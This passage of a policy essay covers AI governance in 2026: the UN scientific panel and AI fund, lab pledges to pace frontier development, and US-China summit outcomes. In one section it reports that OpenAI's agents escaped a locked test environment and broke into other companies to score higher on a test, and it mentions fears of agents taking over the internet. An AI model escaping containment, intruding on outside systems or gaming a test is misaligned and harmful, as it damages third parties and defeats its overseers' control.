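Wider access would also help China as a buyer. In 2024 it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, with more than 140 co-sponsors. The resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, which is hard to reconcile with American chip controls. Developing countries may want the same thing for their own reasons, and China's self-interest doesn't weaken their case. But because China would benefit from sharing, its support for sharing is little evidence that it would accept limits.

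### The United Nations

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report each year on AI's risks and benefits. It is separate from the Scientific Advisory Board, whose brief on verification set out the range of possible oversight. The dialogue is a meeting for governments, companies and others. Its first two sessions are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

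The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it, and neither body can address military AI or demand records from a developer. Even so, the United States voted against the panel's membership when the General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026. Paraguay cast the other vote against, and China voted in favour.

The panel could still help with a later agreement. Governments that negotiate a limit on compute will need estimates of how fast algorithms improve and how many chips it takes to build a dangerous model. They are more likely to accept those estimates from a panel with members from many countries than from an American company or think tank.

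Developing countries have asked the UN for technology as well as advice. Governments agreed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact to work towards better access to open models, training data and compute. Secretary-General António Guterres has since proposed a Global Fund for AI, with a target of $3 billion in voluntary contributions.

An H100 costs $30,000 to $40,000, so the whole fund would buy at most 100,000 chips, less than a tenth of Colossus 2, and leave nothing for buildings, electricity or staff. Anthropic's contract for the Colossus data centres could cost as much as the entire fund in ten weeks. If a hundred countries shared the chips equally, each would get about 1,000. A university could do good research with that many and a health ministry could run existing models, but no recipient could come near the frontier.

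Only the Security Council can impose binding duties on UN members against their will, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The council could therefore act on a great power's laboratories only with that power's consent, as in 1946. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, briefed the council on 23 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

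### What AI companies have promised

Employees and heads of AI companies have gone further than their governments. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a test. OpenAI paused its training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the world might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

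A week after the disclosure, employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They did not demand an immediate slowdown.

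OpenAI supported the idea as a company and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Mowshowitz's main argument for starting early, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that without preparation, governments and companies may be unable to coordinate when they need to, or may have to use much worse methods. This fits the verification research by Harack and colleagues, who expect even a serious effort to take about five years.

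Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps in September:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can examine training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with proper attention to verification.

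Anthropic committed only to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei says the second would need government support because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. For instance, competitors who agree to release products more slowly could face an antitrust case.

The evaluators would be the closest thing yet to inspectors inside a frontier developer, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. But bank supervisors work for the state and have the law behind them, while these evaluators would work for organisations such as METR, at companies that invited them in. China would have little reason to trust their findings unless it could choose some of the evaluators or check their work. The commitment also does not entitle anyone outside the company to use its models.

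Altman said in September that American competition was no excuse for recklessness, and ABC News reported that he had slowed OpenAI's development. Amodei (2026) went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he asks for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and slow frontier development as a whole. He also wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

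These promises are more credible because the companies must give something up to keep them. But nothing prevents a company from dropping them when a rival gets ahead, which is presumably why Amodei wants a law.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Before the Washington meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the meeting, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

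The United States and China settled on two modest measures, a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, if agents like OpenAI's escaped ones broke into a Chinese company, it isn't clear whether Washington would have to report it, or how soon.

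In Shenzhen on 19 November, the two leaders agreed that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". Trump told NBC that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The account from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not include this promise or the guardrails. It says Xi called for human control and for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks.

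The leaders agreed on a promise about military decisions rather than on counting large clusters, probably because the promise required neither of them to reveal anything. It would be very hard to verify, whereas both countries could start counting clusters fairly soon.

The United States and China moved further apart on compute. Three days before their leaders met, the Commerce Department announced its rule on renting chips abroad, and Bessent said the H200 would remain the best Nvidia chip China could buy. The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where unfinished tariff talks will leave them less time for AI.

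### Does the country that is behind want a deal more?

A country that expects to lose a race has good reason to want limits on it. At the September summit, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted them, which is consistent with China wanting limits for this reason. But China would give up almost nothing by communicating and coordinating. An offer to declare its clusters, including the smuggled chips in them, would be much better evidence that it wants limits, and Xi has not made one.

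Chinese leaders may also believe that China isn't behind, or won't be for long. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If Chinese leaders expect to catch up, they would do better to wait, because an agreement signed now could lock in China's disadvantage.

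The production figures suggest that this confidence is misplaced for the next few years, at least in chips. But China's models are only months behind, and its leaders may give that more weight.

The prospect of China catching up should also make the United States more eager to sign a deal while it still has something to trade. Oppenheimer and the other American advisers reasoned this way about the atomic monopoly in 1946. A deal therefore looks most likely if Washington thinks its lead is temporary and Beijing thinks that lead will last. Public statements in late 2026 suggested nearly the opposite, with Washington expecting to stay ahead and Beijing expecting to catch up.

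Amodei's combination of safety talks and export controls runs into the same difficulty. A slower American frontier would help China a lot by giving it time to catch up. But Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, so China would have to slow down too, and would gain very little besides safety. That could be enough if Chinese leaders feared losing control of AI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

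### Could either government deliver?

An American president needs 67 votes in the Senate to ratify a treaty, and the Law of the Sea Convention has never received them. He could sign a political agreement without the Senate, but the next president could abandon it, as Trump abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran. Sharing advanced AI would be even harder to get through Congress. In January 2026 the House voted overwhelmingly to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad, so its members are unlikely to support a deal that gives China more compute.

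Politicians and executives can change their minds, though. In September Trump expected no guardrails, and eight weeks later he favoured minimal ones. Altman, long a supporter of fast progress, changed his tone after one incident at his company. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. An accident on that scale would probably do more to bring about a treaty than any summit, but it might come too late, since Barnett warns that methods and weights may by then have spread too far to be recalled.

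Xi doesn't need the approval of a legislature that could refuse him. Both China and the United States have accepted international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, including visits to private chemical plants. This is some evidence against the usual doubt that a state as secretive as China would ever admit foreign inspectors to sites its army may use. The American experience is less encouraging, because Congress gave the president power to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. If the United States put similar exceptions into an AI treaty, China would surely demand them too, and each side could then keep inspectors out of the data centres that the other most wanted to see.

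Some people have compared the new incident channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, a precedent that supporters of small steps can cite. The two governments agreed on the hotline in 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. However, they did not accept regular inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987. AI agreements could move faster because much of the verification research has already begun, but the companies asking for a slowdown are worried about the next year or two.
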